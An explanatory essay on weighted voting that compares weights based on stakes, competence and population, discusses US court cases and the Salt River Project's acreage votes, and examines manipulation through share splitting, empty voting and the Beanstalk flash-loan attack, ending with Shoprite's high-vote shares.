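Suppose the five-person firm is deciding whether to move to another city. The move would raise the company's value by $20,000, so Ana, with 70% of the shares, would gain $14,000, while Ben, Cleo and Dev would split the other $6,000. Eve can't move, so she would lose her job and $25,000 in pay before finding another.

| Measure | Weight in favour | Eve's weight | Result |
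|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 100% | 0% | Passes |
| Pay | 87.5% | 12.5% | Passes |
| Years served | 90% | 10% | Passes |
| Money at stake | 44.4% | 55.6% | Fails |

The motion passes under every count, although Eve would lose more than everyone else would gain. Averaging the three measures or requiring a majority in each wouldn't help, because none of them reflects how much each person would gain or lose.

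Shares are still a good measure of who gains from higher profits. If Eve's contract promised her $25,000 for losing her job, the move would cost the owners $5,000 overall, and Ana would have a reason to vote no. The strongest part of the economic case for share votes is that when a company has to pay for the harm it does to others, its owners take that harm into account when they vote. But few contracts cover everything a worker can lose, such as the chance to live near a sick parent.

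Even among investors, the number of shares someone owns can be a misleading measure of their interest in the company's success, as Hayden and Bodie argued in *The False Promise of One Share, One Vote* (2008). An investor might own 100 shares and also hold contracts that, when the price falls, gain as much as 150 shares would lose. That investor has 100 votes and a reason to want the company to do badly.

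Pay roughly measures what someone would lose if the job disappeared, but a well-paid engineer may find another job in a week while a cleaner looks for months. Years served may reflect skills and friendships that are hard to take elsewhere. Years served also measure past loyalty. A group might want to reward that loyalty, but it isn't a stake in what happens next.

Measures based on property could also give rich people more votes on almost everything. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) argue that the amount of money at stake doesn't show how strong an interest is. A small group about to lose a place that is central to its way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with a large investment there. They accept that some rich people, having many interests, will still have more influence. This may be a serious problem in practice, since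 money is much easier to measure than a way of life.

### When rough estimates are enough

Some differences in stakes are so large that nobody needs to measure them exactly. *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) describes an imaginary vote on allowing taller buildings in a city. Renters at risk of losing their homes are 10% of the residents and have stakes of 100 each. The other 90% are homeowners with stakes of 1, who worry about property values. Out of every 100 residents, the renters have a total stake of 1,000 and the homeowners 90, but the homeowners win if all votes count equally. The renters would win if each of their votes counted more than nine times as much as a homeowner's, so estimating their stakes at 20 instead of 100 would still give the right result.

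Flanigan and colleagues prove that plurality voting weighted by stakes, with m options, always chooses one with at least 1/m of the best option's total benefit. Equal votes can't guarantee any fixed fraction of that benefit, however small. Errors in estimating stakes weaken the guarantee only in proportion to their size. However, knowing the stakes does little to improve most other voting rules that don't use chance.

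A group can also let people show their own stakes. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed giving everyone the same total amount of voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. In the pub, each third could spend all its votes on the question it cared about and win. Flanigan and colleagues study a similar system, which works best when people have similar total stakes across all the questions. Angell and Huseby reject the equal total because they think a person's say in one decision should depend only on that decision. Under the equal total, someone facing several serious threats at once would have less say over each.

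The largest difference in weights is often between people with a vote and people with none. In 2006, about 53% of voters in the city of Stockholm supported a permanent tax on driving into the centre. Fourteen surrounding municipalities held their own votes because many of their residents drove into the city, and about 60% of voters there opposed the tax. Berndt Rasmussen notes that 52.5% of all the votes combined were against it. But a combined vote would have counted a daily commuter the same as someone who hardly ever went to Stockholm, so it wouldn't have reflected each person's stake well either.

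If every voter must have an equal vote, it may be best to leave some people out. In *Optimal enfranchisement*, Fleurbaey and Lojkine (2025) show that limiting the vote to those with the highest stakes can produce the most benefit, and that the group should be smaller when stakes are more concentrated. The neighbours would do as well by letting Lena decide alone as by using votes of 5, 2 and 2. Including more people can help when each is, for example, 60% likely to favour yes, independently of the others. A large electorate will then nearly always choose yes, which is usually the better option, while a single voter chooses it only 60% of the time.

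### Votes for better judgement

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted everyone to have a vote but educated people to have several. In 1859 he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, three for a foreman, and five or six for a lawyer, doctor or clergyman. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he added that the educated must never have enough extra votes to outvote everyone else, and that poor people should be able to earn extra votes by passing an examination. From 1893 until after the First World War, Belgium gave some men two or three votes, partly for education but also for property.

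Competence is easiest to study when everyone wants the same thing and only disagrees about how to get it. In 1982 the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush found the best weights for this case. Suppose voter i is right with probability pᵢ, voters make mistakes independently, and each answer is equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, voter i's weight should be

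wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

Someone who is right 90% of the time is right nine times for every mistake, so their yes multiplies the odds that yes is correct by nine. A yes from someone who is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds by 7/3. If the voters judge independently, these factors multiply together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the group can use the logarithm of each voter's factor as that voter's weight.

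Suppose three voters are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time. If the last two disagree with the first, their combined evidence is 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, which is weaker than the first voter's 9 to 1. The group should therefore always follow the first voter. If two more voters who are right 70% of the time join, the other four can outweigh the first only if they all agree.

| Voters' accuracy | Equal votes | Best voter alone | Best weights |
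|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70%, 70% | 86.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 90%, 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 89.0% | 90.0% | 91.7% |

In the first group, weights in proportion to accuracy, such as 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, wouldn't improve on equal votes, because any two voters would still have a majority. Under the right weights, the best voter gets a much larger share of the vote, and someone who is right only half the time gets none.

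### Who decides who is competent?

The gain from weighting depends on knowing how accurate people are. Suppose the first voter in the group of three is really right only 70% of the time, like the others. Equal votes would give the right answer 78.4% of the time, so the group loses 8.4 percentage points by following that voter. If the group is right about its expert, it gains 3.2 points. The expert has to be right more than about 84.5% of the time to do better alone than in an equal vote with the other two.

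A group that often makes the same kind of judgement, such as whether to approve a loan, can use a record of past decisions to help set weights. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) proposes setting weights from people's scores on an assessment, with a limit on each person's influence. The limit reduces the damage from an inaccurate score, but someone still has to write the questions. Until the 1960s, officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, often by giving them harder questions or marking their answers more strictly.

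The formula can also go wrong when people make the same mistakes. Suppose three experts, each right 90% of the time, read the same report and always agree. Five other people are each right 70% of the time, independently. The formula treats the experts as three separate sources, so they outweigh everyone else and the group is right 90% of the time. If the formula counted them as one expert, the others could overrule them when at least four of the five disagreed with them, and the group would be right 92.5% of the time. People with the same education may often make the same mistakes, which is a problem for Mill's proposal in particular.

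Brighouse and Fleurbaey make the more basic objection that being better informed doesn't give someone the right to represent other people's interests. An engineer may know which route for a road is cheapest without knowing or caring what it would be like to live beside it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think experts should influence a vote by persuading other voters, but they allow that extra votes may be acceptable when everyone has the same interests.

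This leaves fairly few settings where competence weights would be fair, such as a panel of doctors agreeing on a diagnosis or a fund's managers choosing investments. Even there, a group may do better by letting its less certain members abstain, as in Bouton and colleagues' model of shareholder voting. Those members can then defer to someone they trust without anyone officially ranking the group.

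### Equal votes as a mark of equal standing

Some defenders of equal votes accept that unequal votes could produce better decisions, but object that a person with a smaller vote has a lower rank. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, for example, argued in 2014 that democracy is valuable partly because no citizen has to be another's social inferior. If Mill's lawyer has six votes and the labourer has one, the labourer sees at every election that the state considers the lawyer's opinion worth more.

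The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that giving people's interests equal consideration requires giving them equal power over matters they share. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that this holds only when people have similar stakes. Equal votes can also be disrespectful when they let a majority who hardly care about a decision overrule someone whose life it could ruin.

The reply is strongest when the people with extra votes change from one decision to the next. In the pub, each third has more weight on one question and less on the other two, so nobody has a higher rank overall. But Ana has 70% of the firm's share votes on every question. Weights that favour the same people every time are much closer to a ranking, even if they seem justified for each decision.

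Weighting votes by stakes also requires someone to measure the stakes, which is a problem because people tend to think that their own interests are important and that others exaggerate theirs. Equal votes avoid that argument, and anyone can check that the group has applied them correctly. These advantages may justify some worse decisions, especially when the differences in stakes are small or disputed.

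A common response is that the demand for equal votes applies more to states than to associations. A state can tax and imprison people, most of whom never chose to join it, and leaving may mean giving up their home, language and family. A company doesn't decide anyone's rights as a citizen, and people who dislike its voting rules can usually avoid buying its shares or quickly sell the ones they have.

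Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that the freedom to join or leave justifies unequal votes in every private group. Quitting a job can be expensive, and someone who took it to escape poverty may have had little choice. For this reason, they think companies, patriarchal families and some religious groups are too undemocratic. Their argument is persuasive for workers with few other options, but much less so for investors who can sell their shares. In a small town with one large employer, the workers may need to be treated more like citizens than like shareholders.

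### When people vote through delegates

Giving people equal votes is harder when they vote through delegates from places of different sizes. The square-root law gives citizens an equal chance of deciding the outcome, assuming everyone votes as if tossing a coin. Researchers who started from other goals have mostly found that the right weights depend on how alike people in the same place are.

In 2006, Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson looked for the weights that would produce the most total benefit when each delegate votes as most people in their country want. Under this aim, a delegate's weight should match how much the country's people can expect to gain, on balance, when the delegate's side wins. If everyone has an equal stake, this gain is the average margin between the two sides in that country.

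Suppose one country has 10,000 voters and another has 40,000. If every voter tosses a coin, the average margin between yes and no votes is about 80 in the smaller country and 160 in the larger, so the larger country should have twice the weight. Suppose instead that all voters in a country have the same chance of voting yes, and that this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The average margins are then about 5,000 and 20,000, so the larger country should have four times the weight. Weights should therefore be proportional to the square root of population when people's opinions are independent, and to population itself when whole countries tend to lean one way.

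Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, looked for voting weights that would give every citizen equal influence when the options lie on a scale, such as a tax rate. In their model, each delegate supports the position of the middle voter at home, and the assembly chooses the weighted middle of the delegates' positions. A delegate's chance of being in the middle depends on their weight and on how often their position is close to the centre.

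When everyone's opinions are independent, the middle voter in a large country is usually closer to the centre than the middle voter in a small one. If a country has four times as many people, its middle voter's position varies half as much, which doubles its delegate's chance of deciding the result. Doubling the delegate's weight as well gives the country four times the influence, so weights proportional to the square root of population give citizens equal influence.

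This advantage nearly disappears when people in the same country have even slightly similar opinions. In Kurz and colleagues' model, each person's position is the sum of a national part and a personal part:

νₗ = μᵢ + εₗ

The national part, μᵢ, is shared by all voters in country i, and the personal part, εₗ, is specific to voter l. Suppose both follow bell curves and the standard deviation of the national part is a tenth that of the personal part, so the correlation between two people in the same country is about 1%. In an assembly with many countries, a country with 40,000 voters would then need about 3.98 times the weight of one with 10,000, instead of twice the weight.

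A third goal is to keep the assembly's vote as close as possible to the balance of opinion among all citizens. *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025) uses a model that physicists developed for magnets to study which weights achieve this when people influence one another's opinions. If people in the same place influence one another only weakly, the weights are again proportional to the square root of population, but above a critical strength of influence they are proportional to population itself.

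So three different ideas of fairness lead to much the same answer. Since people in the same place tend to vote alike, this agreement strengthens the case for weights close to population.

### Where American courts drew the line

American courts have had to decide which public bodies must give people equal votes. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the US Supreme Court considered Alabama's legislature, which still used districts based on the 1900 census. One county with 15,417 people had as many state senators as another with more than 600,000. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that legislators "represent people, not trees or acres", and the Court held that seats in both houses of a state legislature must be apportioned by population.

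The Court wanted each citizen to have "an equally effective voice". Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012), in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, point out that this standard is vague when delegates represent places of different sizes, because it could support several sets of weights.

In *Kramer v. Union Free School District* (1969), the US Supreme Court rejected a rule meant to limit voting to people with a stake in the outcome. A New York law let people vote in some school elections only if they owned or rented property in the district or had children in its schools. A 31-year-old man who lived with his parents sued and won. The Court noted that the rule excluded people with a real interest in the schools but included others with hardly any, such as a young man who rented a flat and paid no state or federal taxes.

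In *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973), however, the Court allowed a water district to weight votes by the value of land. The district stored and distributed water for 193,000 acres of California farmland. Only 77 people lived there, and four companies farmed about 85% of the land. Landowners paid for the district's work according to how much their land benefited, and had one vote for every $100 of their land's assessed value. The Court held that equal votes weren't necessary because the district had a limited purpose and its decisions affected landowners much more than anyone else.

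Justice William Douglas disagreed, citing a flood in 1969. The largest company, J.G. Boswell, had enough votes to choose a majority of the board, which decided not to divert water into another lake basin, where Boswell leased farmland. One resident, whose home was about 15 feet below the highest level of the flood, owned no farmland and had no vote. The landowners' payments were a reasonable measure of their stakes in irrigation, but not of other people's stakes in flood protection.

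### Votes by the acre in Arizona

The Court went further in *Ball v. James* (1981), which concerned the Salt River Project in and around Phoenix. The project began by supplying water to farms, but it had also become one of Arizona's largest electricity companies. Its power district let only landowners vote and allocated most votes in proportion to acreage. By then the district contained almost half the state's people, and electricity brought in about 98% of its operating income.

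The Court upheld the system by five votes to four. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the district couldn't pass general laws or run services such as schools and roads. Its electricity business had grown out of its water business, and the people who bought its electricity were like any other company's customers. Landowners also took on risks that other residents didn't, because the district could tax their land by the acre and place claims on it.

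Justice Byron White replied that the district's size and its electricity business made it very different from the one in *Salyer*. The people who paid for the power had a large stake in its price, and many of them had no vote. In *Cipriano v. City of Houma* (1969), the Court had struck down a Louisiana law that let only property taxpayers vote on bonds for a city's utilities, partly because everyone who used the utilities had an interest in them. White's argument seems better if votes are meant to follow stakes. Stewart's depends more on whether the district is a government or a business, which is closer to the distinction between states and associations.

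The project still allots votes by acreage in elections for the president, the vice president and ten of the power district's fourteen directors. A landowner has one vote per acre, and a fraction of a vote for a smaller plot. Landowners elect the other four directors with one vote each. People who rent their homes can't vote in either kind of election, although the project supplies electricity to more than a million customers.

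On April 7, 2026, the project held an election for president, vice president and half of the directors. In the acreage vote, a homeowner with a fifth of an acre had 0.2 votes, and someone with 100 acres had 100 votes, the same as 500 such homeowners combined.

| Decision | Who has a lot at stake | How well acreage measures it |
|---|---|---|
| How to share irrigation water | Farmers and other landowners who use it | Fairly well |
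| Whether land should secure the project's debts | Landowners | Fairly well |
| How much electricity should cost | Everyone who pays a bill, including renters | Badly |
| Where to build a power station | People who live nearby | Badly |

The at-large seats reduce the advantage of owning more land, but they do nothing for people who own none. The project could keep votes by the acre for water and give each household with an electricity account one vote on electricity. Electricity income has long helped to pay for water, so some decisions affect both, and the project could require a majority in each count for those. Landowners might reasonably object that their land carries risks that a tenant can escape by moving. That is a reason to give them extra weight in decisions about borrowing, but not about every electricity bill.

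## How are weighted votes gamed, and who gets to change the weights?

Even a fair set of weights can fail if people rearrange their holdings just before a vote. Vote ceilings, square-root rules and one vote per shareholder all reward splitting a holding, while extra votes for large blocks reward pooling.

For example, suppose the five-person firm gave one vote per share, plus 20 extra votes to anyone with at least 20 shares. Ana would have 90 votes, Ben 15, Cleo 10 and Dev 5. If Dev transferred five shares to Ben, Ben would have 20 shares and 40 votes, and the two of them would hold 28.6% of all votes, up from 16.7%. Alan Miller's reallocation invariance rules out both tricks, but many real voting rules don't satisfy it.

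### Insurance agents at the PCCW meeting

In 2009 Richard Li, chairman of the Hong Kong telecoms company PCCW, tried to take it private in a deal worth US$2.1 billion. Small shareholders would have received HK$4.50 a share. As in an English scheme of arrangement, the deal needed approval from holders of 75% of the shares voted and from more than half of the shareholders voting.

Li's side was struggling to win the count by number, according to The Financial Express' *Hong Kong telecom PCCW abandons privatisation bid*. Hong Kong's securities regulator told the court that a senior manager at the insurer Fortis had bought 500,000 PCCW shares and given them to agents as a supposed bonus, on condition that they supported the deal. At the offer price, those shares were worth about US$290,000, or 0.014% of the deal's value. PCCW, Li's investment company and Fortis denied wrongdoing. Manifest's *PCCW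 proxy ballot irregularities kill buyout* reported that hundreds of agents were involved and that they voted overwhelmingly in favour.

The first judge, Susan Kwan, let the deal go ahead. According to FinanceAsia, she reasoned that share splitting was legal, that the agents were real shareholders, and that it would be unfair to ignore votes for the deal when the court would not ignore votes against it.

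The Court of Appeal reversed this decision in April 2009. According to the Securities and Futures Commission's *Court of Appeal publishes ruling in PCCW case* (2009), the court treated splitting shares to manipulate the result as an abuse, and confirmed that a judge must do more than check the totals. Hong Kong later changed the law too, and handing out shares to more people no longer helps. Since 2014, takeovers of this kind have needed the support of 75% of the shares voted, and they fail if holders of more than 10% of all the shares not connected to the bidder vote against.

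### 443 people with one share each

In England in 2017, a shareholder tried to block a takeover by splitting shares. Severn Trent, a water company, had offered £18.25 a share for its smaller neighbour Dee Valley. Moore reports in *Share splitting fails to derail scheme* that an employee who opposed the takeover bought 461 shares and gave one each to 443 people, which more than doubled the number of registered shareholders. The 443 shares were worth £8,085 at the offer price.

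Supporters of the takeover had more than 75% of the shares voted, but the new shareholders turned the count of shareholders against it, as Mondaq's *Failed attempt to block a takeover scheme by share splitting* explains. The chairman of the meeting then rejected their votes, and the High Court approved the deal. According to the National Law Review, the judge held that the chairman could protect the meeting from manipulation, because the only purpose of the share transfers was to defeat the takeover.

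Rejecting the votes was the only way to save the deal because, as Erskine Chambers notes, an English court can't approve a deal that has lost the headcount, however good it is. A judge can still refuse a deal that has won both counts, as the Hong Kong court did with PCCW's.

A test based on motive works well when someone gives away hundreds of single shares during a takeover. It would be much harder to apply if an opponent had sold small holdings over several months to people with their own reasons for voting no. IFLR's *Corporate share splitting the grand scheme of things* (2017) describes the ruling's wider effect as unclear because the facts were so unusual.

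Australian judges can disregard the count of shareholders by number, but had never done so by 2017, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Court stops share splitting from de-railing a scheme of arrangement*, which argues for abolishing that count. The count was already a poor measure of what small investors want, because a bank that holds shares for thousands of customers may appear in the register as one shareholder.

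### False identities and power

If a voter splits its weight among several identities that always vote together, the results of an ordinary weighted count don't change. But their combined power, as measured by an index, can change. This matters if a group divides money according to the index, or if each identity can bargain for part of the winnings.

Suppose two partners must agree on every deal, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 50%. If one of them registers under two names, all three registered partners must agree, and the two names together have 66.7%. Splitting can also reduce a voter's power. On a council where X has two votes, Y and Z have one each, and a motion needs three, X has an index of 66.7%. If X splits into two members with one vote each, any three of the four members can pass a motion, and X's two identities together have 50%.

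Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, give upper and lower bounds on how much splitting can change a voter's power. If one of n voters splits in two, the pair's combined Shapley–Shubik index is between

2/(n + 1) and 2n/(n + 1)

times the old one. So in a group of five, splitting in two can't raise a voter's index by more than two thirds, or cut it by more than two thirds.

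The proof counts voting orders. Suppose the original voter is pivotal in position k of an order, and either of the two identities can vote first after the split. If the first has enough weight to reach the quota without the second, it takes the pivotal position, and the second can go in any of the n − k + 1 places after it. If not, the second is pivotal, and the first can go in any of the k places before it. Either way there are between 1 and n places, so with two choices of who goes first, each old order produces between 2 and 2n new ones in which one of the pair is pivotal. The split multiplies the total number of orders by n + 1, which gives the two bounds.

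*Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) proves that even if several large voters each split into many identities, their combined Shapley–Shubik index can't be more than double their share of the weight. Large voters with 30% of the votes could therefore have at most 60% of the power. The paper also conjectures that splitting can't reduce their power too much.

### Votes without ownership

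People can also acquire votes without taking on the risks of ownership. The legal scholars Henry Hu and Bernard Black called this empty voting in 2006. One way is to borrow shares. The borrower usually gets the votes and can return the shares after the meeting, while the lender still gains or loses when the price changes.

One of Hu and Black's examples is Laxey Partners, a hedge fund that owned about 1% of the property company British Land in 2002. Just before the company counted holdings, Laxey borrowed 42 million more shares. It then had more than 9% of the votes, which it cast in favour of breaking up the company.

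Borrowing shares can be very cheap. At a fee of 0.5% a year, $10 million of shares costs about $137 to borrow for one day, although the borrower must also put up security for the loan.

Investors can also buy shares and cancel out the risk. In 2004 the drug company Mylan agreed to buy King Pharmaceuticals for about $4 billion. The hedge fund Perry Capital owned King shares, so it would gain if Mylan went through with the purchase, even at too high a price. Perry bought 9.9% of Mylan and used other contracts to offset any change in Mylan's share price. It could then vote as a large Mylan shareholder without losing anything if the deal was bad for Mylan. (Mylan dropped the deal in 2005, before its shareholders could vote.)

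Blockchain projects are even more exposed, because software can lend tokens for a few seconds. Beanstalk, a project that gave votes to depositors, had an emergency procedure that let a two-thirds majority pass a proposal after one day. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to send the project's funds to the attacker. The next day, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency, deposited it to reach two thirds of the votes, passed the proposal and repaid the loan, all in a single transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $80 million.

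Weighting votes by how long people have held their tokens would have stopped this attack, but people can still borrow tokens for longer. A commenter in the forum thread *Voting on How Zcash Should Be Governed is a Trivially Easy Problem*, about the cryptocurrency Zcash, argues that when lending markets work well, this amounts to paying to vote. If each coin earns one vote per day, a vote costs a day's interest on one coin. Borrowers pay that interest, and owners who keep their coins to vote give it up.

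The comparison with owners overlooks that owners lose money if their votes damage the currency, while borrowers don't. The comment's other objection applies to owners too, because a whistleblower who depends on Zcash to hide payments may have more at stake than a company holding many coins for its customers.

### What the defences cost

Most defences against splitting and borrowing make voting slower or exclude some honest voters.

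| Defence | What it stops | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking identities | One person voting under several names | Less privacy, and no help against gifts to real people |
| Letting a court or chairman reject votes | Transfers with an obvious motive | Nobody knows the result until a judge has ruled |
| Dropping the count by number | Splitting | Small holders lose a veto |
| Counting holdings from before the motion was announced | Borrowing for one vote | People who have since sold can still vote |
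| Requiring a minimum holding period | Short loans | New owners can't vote |
| Having lenders recall their shares | Voting with borrowed shares | Lenders lose fees |
| Delaying the effect of a vote | Theft that others can notice in time | Urgent repairs have to wait |

A group can often choose a defence that suits the decision. Beanstalk could have kept its emergency procedure for repairs but required a longer delay for any proposal that moved money out of the project. Companies could require shares to be held longer before they carry votes on a merger than on routine business, since a merger gives outsiders more reason to borrow votes.

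Disclosure would help too. If large voters had to report their shares together with any borrowing and offsetting contracts, other shareholders would know when someone stood to gain from a bad decision. But they might learn this too late, and disclosure wouldn't take away that voter's votes.

### When today's votes set tomorrow's weights

Members who can vote themselves more weight don't need to borrow votes. When the five-person firm counts votes by pay, Ben and Cleo have 52.5% of the weight. If they use that majority to give themselves a 10% raise every year and the others no raise, they will have 68.3% of the weight after seven years, enough to also win votes that need two thirds.

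Votes on membership can have the same effect faster. If a club of 11 members with one vote each is split 6 to 5, and the majority admits two allies a year, the majority will have two thirds of the votes after two years.

A group can slow this down by letting outsiders set pay, excluding people from votes on their own rewards, or making new members wait before voting. But excluding Ben and Cleo from votes on their own raises might not be enough if each can vote for the other's.

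Share grants to executives pose a milder version of this problem. In November 2026, shareholders of Shoprite, a South African supermarket group, voted on giving its chief executive, Pieter Engelbrecht, 525,000 shares worth more than 176 million rand. According to Daily Dispatch's *Shoprite shareholders push back against R176m incentive plan for CEO* (2026), ordinary shareholders cast 46.19% of their votes against the grant, but Christo Wiese's special high-vote shares raised total support to 70.91%. The grant is only about 0.1% of the ordinary shares, so it barely changes anyone's weight.

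The plan had the support of 53.81% of the ordinary vote even without the high-vote shares, which Daily Dispatch credits with getting it through. Wiese also owned 10.68% of the ordinary shares. If he voted all of them for the plan, about 53% of the remaining ordinary votes were against it, so his ordinary shares may have been enough to decide the result on a simple majority.

### Would a voting rule survive its own vote?

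Members may also vote on the voting rule itself. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson called a rule self-stable if no alternative could win enough support under that rule to replace it. They compared rules that give everyone equal votes but require majorities of different sizes. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) summarises their result as showing that a simple majority is the only stable rule when a group uses one rule both for ordinary decisions and for changing that rule.

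This is partly because, if everyone is equally likely to favour any given motion, a simple majority gives each person the best chance of being on the winning side. They would therefore all vote to replace a two-thirds rule with a simple majority.

In 2016 Yaron Azrieli and Semin Kim extended the question to weighted majority rules in *On the Self-(In)stability of Weighted Majority Rules*, and found that only a few, of a very particular form, are self-stable. The firm is an example of how the others can fail. Suppose members vote on ordinary motions as if by tossing coins, and want the rule that gives them the best chance of winning.

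| Member | Averaged weights | One person, one vote | Only Ben, Cleo and Dev vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 87.5% | 68.75% | 50% |
| Ben, Cleo and Dev | 62.5% each | 68.75% each | 75% each |
| Eve | 50% | 68.75% | 50% |

Everyone except Ana would do better with equal votes, and those four hold 60% of the averaged weight, so they can make the change. But equal votes aren't stable either, because Ben, Cleo and Dev would then have three of the five votes and could exclude Ana and Eve.

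That last rule is stable because changing it takes two of the three remaining voters, and no new rule can make two of them both better off. Two people who vote by coin toss disagree half the time, and then only one of them can win, so their average chance of winning can't be more than 75%, which they already have. Ana's control under the share count is also stable, since Ana would have no reason to give it up.

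The firm's members can propose rules that treat people differently, which is why equal votes fail here but survive in Barberà and Jackson's result. The example is a good reason to make weights harder to change than ordinary policies, although real colleagues might refuse to exclude two people just to win a little more often. If the firm required a two-thirds majority to change its voting rule, both proposals would fail with 60%. Azrieli and Kim suggest that this kind of instability may explain why groups often have stricter rules for changing the voting system.

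The drawback is that a stricter rule also protects bad weights. If Ana had 40% of the vote because of a mistake in an old payroll, the other four couldn't correct it without Ana's help.

### Expiry clauses and separate consent

Setting an end date for extra votes when a group creates them is easier than removing them later. The online discount company Groupon set such a date when it went public in 2011. Its founders held shares with 150 votes each, and five years later all shares automatically converted into a single class with equal votes.

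Ending founders' extra votes on a fixed date fits the evidence that those votes do more good early in a company's life. But the date may fall in the middle of a project that needs patience. A deadline also does little if founders can use their extra votes to extend it, so only the low-vote shareholders should decide on an extension.

Extra votes can instead end with an event such as a founder's death, departure or sale of shares. Shoprite has such a clause. In 2000, Wiese received 305.6 million high-vote shares, called deferred shares. Thibault, the company through which Wiese holds them, sold some of its ordinary shares in 2017, so the votes on 40.7 million deferred shares (13% of them) lapsed. Shoprite didn't have to pay Wiese to give up those votes.

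Such clauses can fail to cover a sale of the company that holds the shares. Shoprite Holdings' *Detailed Terms of the Proposed Transaction with the Shoprite Deferred Shares* (2019) warned that someone might gain great influence over Shoprite by buying Thibault, the company that held the deferred shares. A better clause would also apply when control of the holding company changes.

Requiring separate approval from low-vote shareholders protects them from changes that would make their position worse. It doesn't help them remove existing extra votes, because the owner of those votes can usually also block their removal. Without an expiry clause, low-vote shareholders may have to pay the owner to agree.

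### Shoprite's two attempts to buy out extra votes

In April 2019 Shoprite proposed giving Wiese's companies 20 million new ordinary shares, worth about 3.3 billion rand, in exchange for ending the deferred shares. The board expected equal votes to attract more institutional investors.

| | Before | After the proposed deal |
|---|---|---|
| Wiese's companies, votes | 42.3% | 17.8% |
| Wiese's companies, ownership | 14.8% | 17.8% |
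| Other shareholders, votes | 57.7% | 82.2% |
| Other shareholders, ownership | 85.2% | 82.2% |

The number of shares would have grown by 3.6%, so the other shareholders would have needed the company's value to rise by the same percentage to break even.

Many objected to the price. Under the company's rules, Shoprite could buy back the deferred shares for 0.1 cent each, or about 265,000 rand in total, if Thibault's ordinary shares were moved to another Wiese company. The 3.3 billion rand was therefore almost entirely a payment for Wiese's consent. BusinessLIVE (2019) reported that the investment chief of Coronation, an asset manager, called it an extremely high price for removing a fairly low risk. STANLIB's *Spotlight on Shoprite Governance* explains that the firm also wanted to end the unequal votes but couldn't support the deal on those terms.

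Only the other shareholders would have voted on the deal. Shoprite added a stricter condition that would end the deal before the meeting if holders of more than 15% of the shares held by this group (about 13% of all ordinary shares) gave written notice that they would vote no. In IOL's *Wiese stays active at Shoprite*, Wiese said he had accepted this high bar so that other shareholders wouldn't feel prejudiced. Shoprite Holdings (2019) cancelled the deal in June after objections passed 15%, despite broad support in principle for removing the deferred shares.

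In November 2019, 61.2% of the ordinary votes opposed Wiese's re-election as a director, according to Shoprite Holdings' *Results of Annual General Meeting* (2019). All the deferred votes supported him, which brought total support to 60.7%, and he stayed on as chairman.

Wiese's family could also raise money without giving up control by borrowing against its ordinary shares, whereas votes lapse when Thibault sells ordinary shares. In June 2026 one of the family's companies pledged ordinary shares worth 3.07 billion rand as security, and Shoprite Holdings (2026) confirmed that this didn't affect their voting rights or those of the deferred shares.

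Tarrant (2026) reported a second attempt to remove Wiese's high-voting shares in *Shoprite to dismantle Wiese's high-voting share structure in R600m deal* on November 20, 2026, less than two weeks after the report on Engelbrecht's share grant. The price of 600 million rand is less than a fifth of the 2019 offer. Shoprite's share price has also roughly doubled since then, so the new price is worth only about 1.8 million shares, compared with the 20 million Wiese would have received in 2019.

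If the deal goes through, the shareholders who refused in 2019 will have saved a lot of money but had unequal votes for seven more years. Their separate veto probably helped, because Wiese couldn't use the deferred shares to approve the payment. But Wiese was 78 in 2019, and an owner's age may also affect the price of control. An expiry clause in 2000 could have ended the extra votes without either negotiation.
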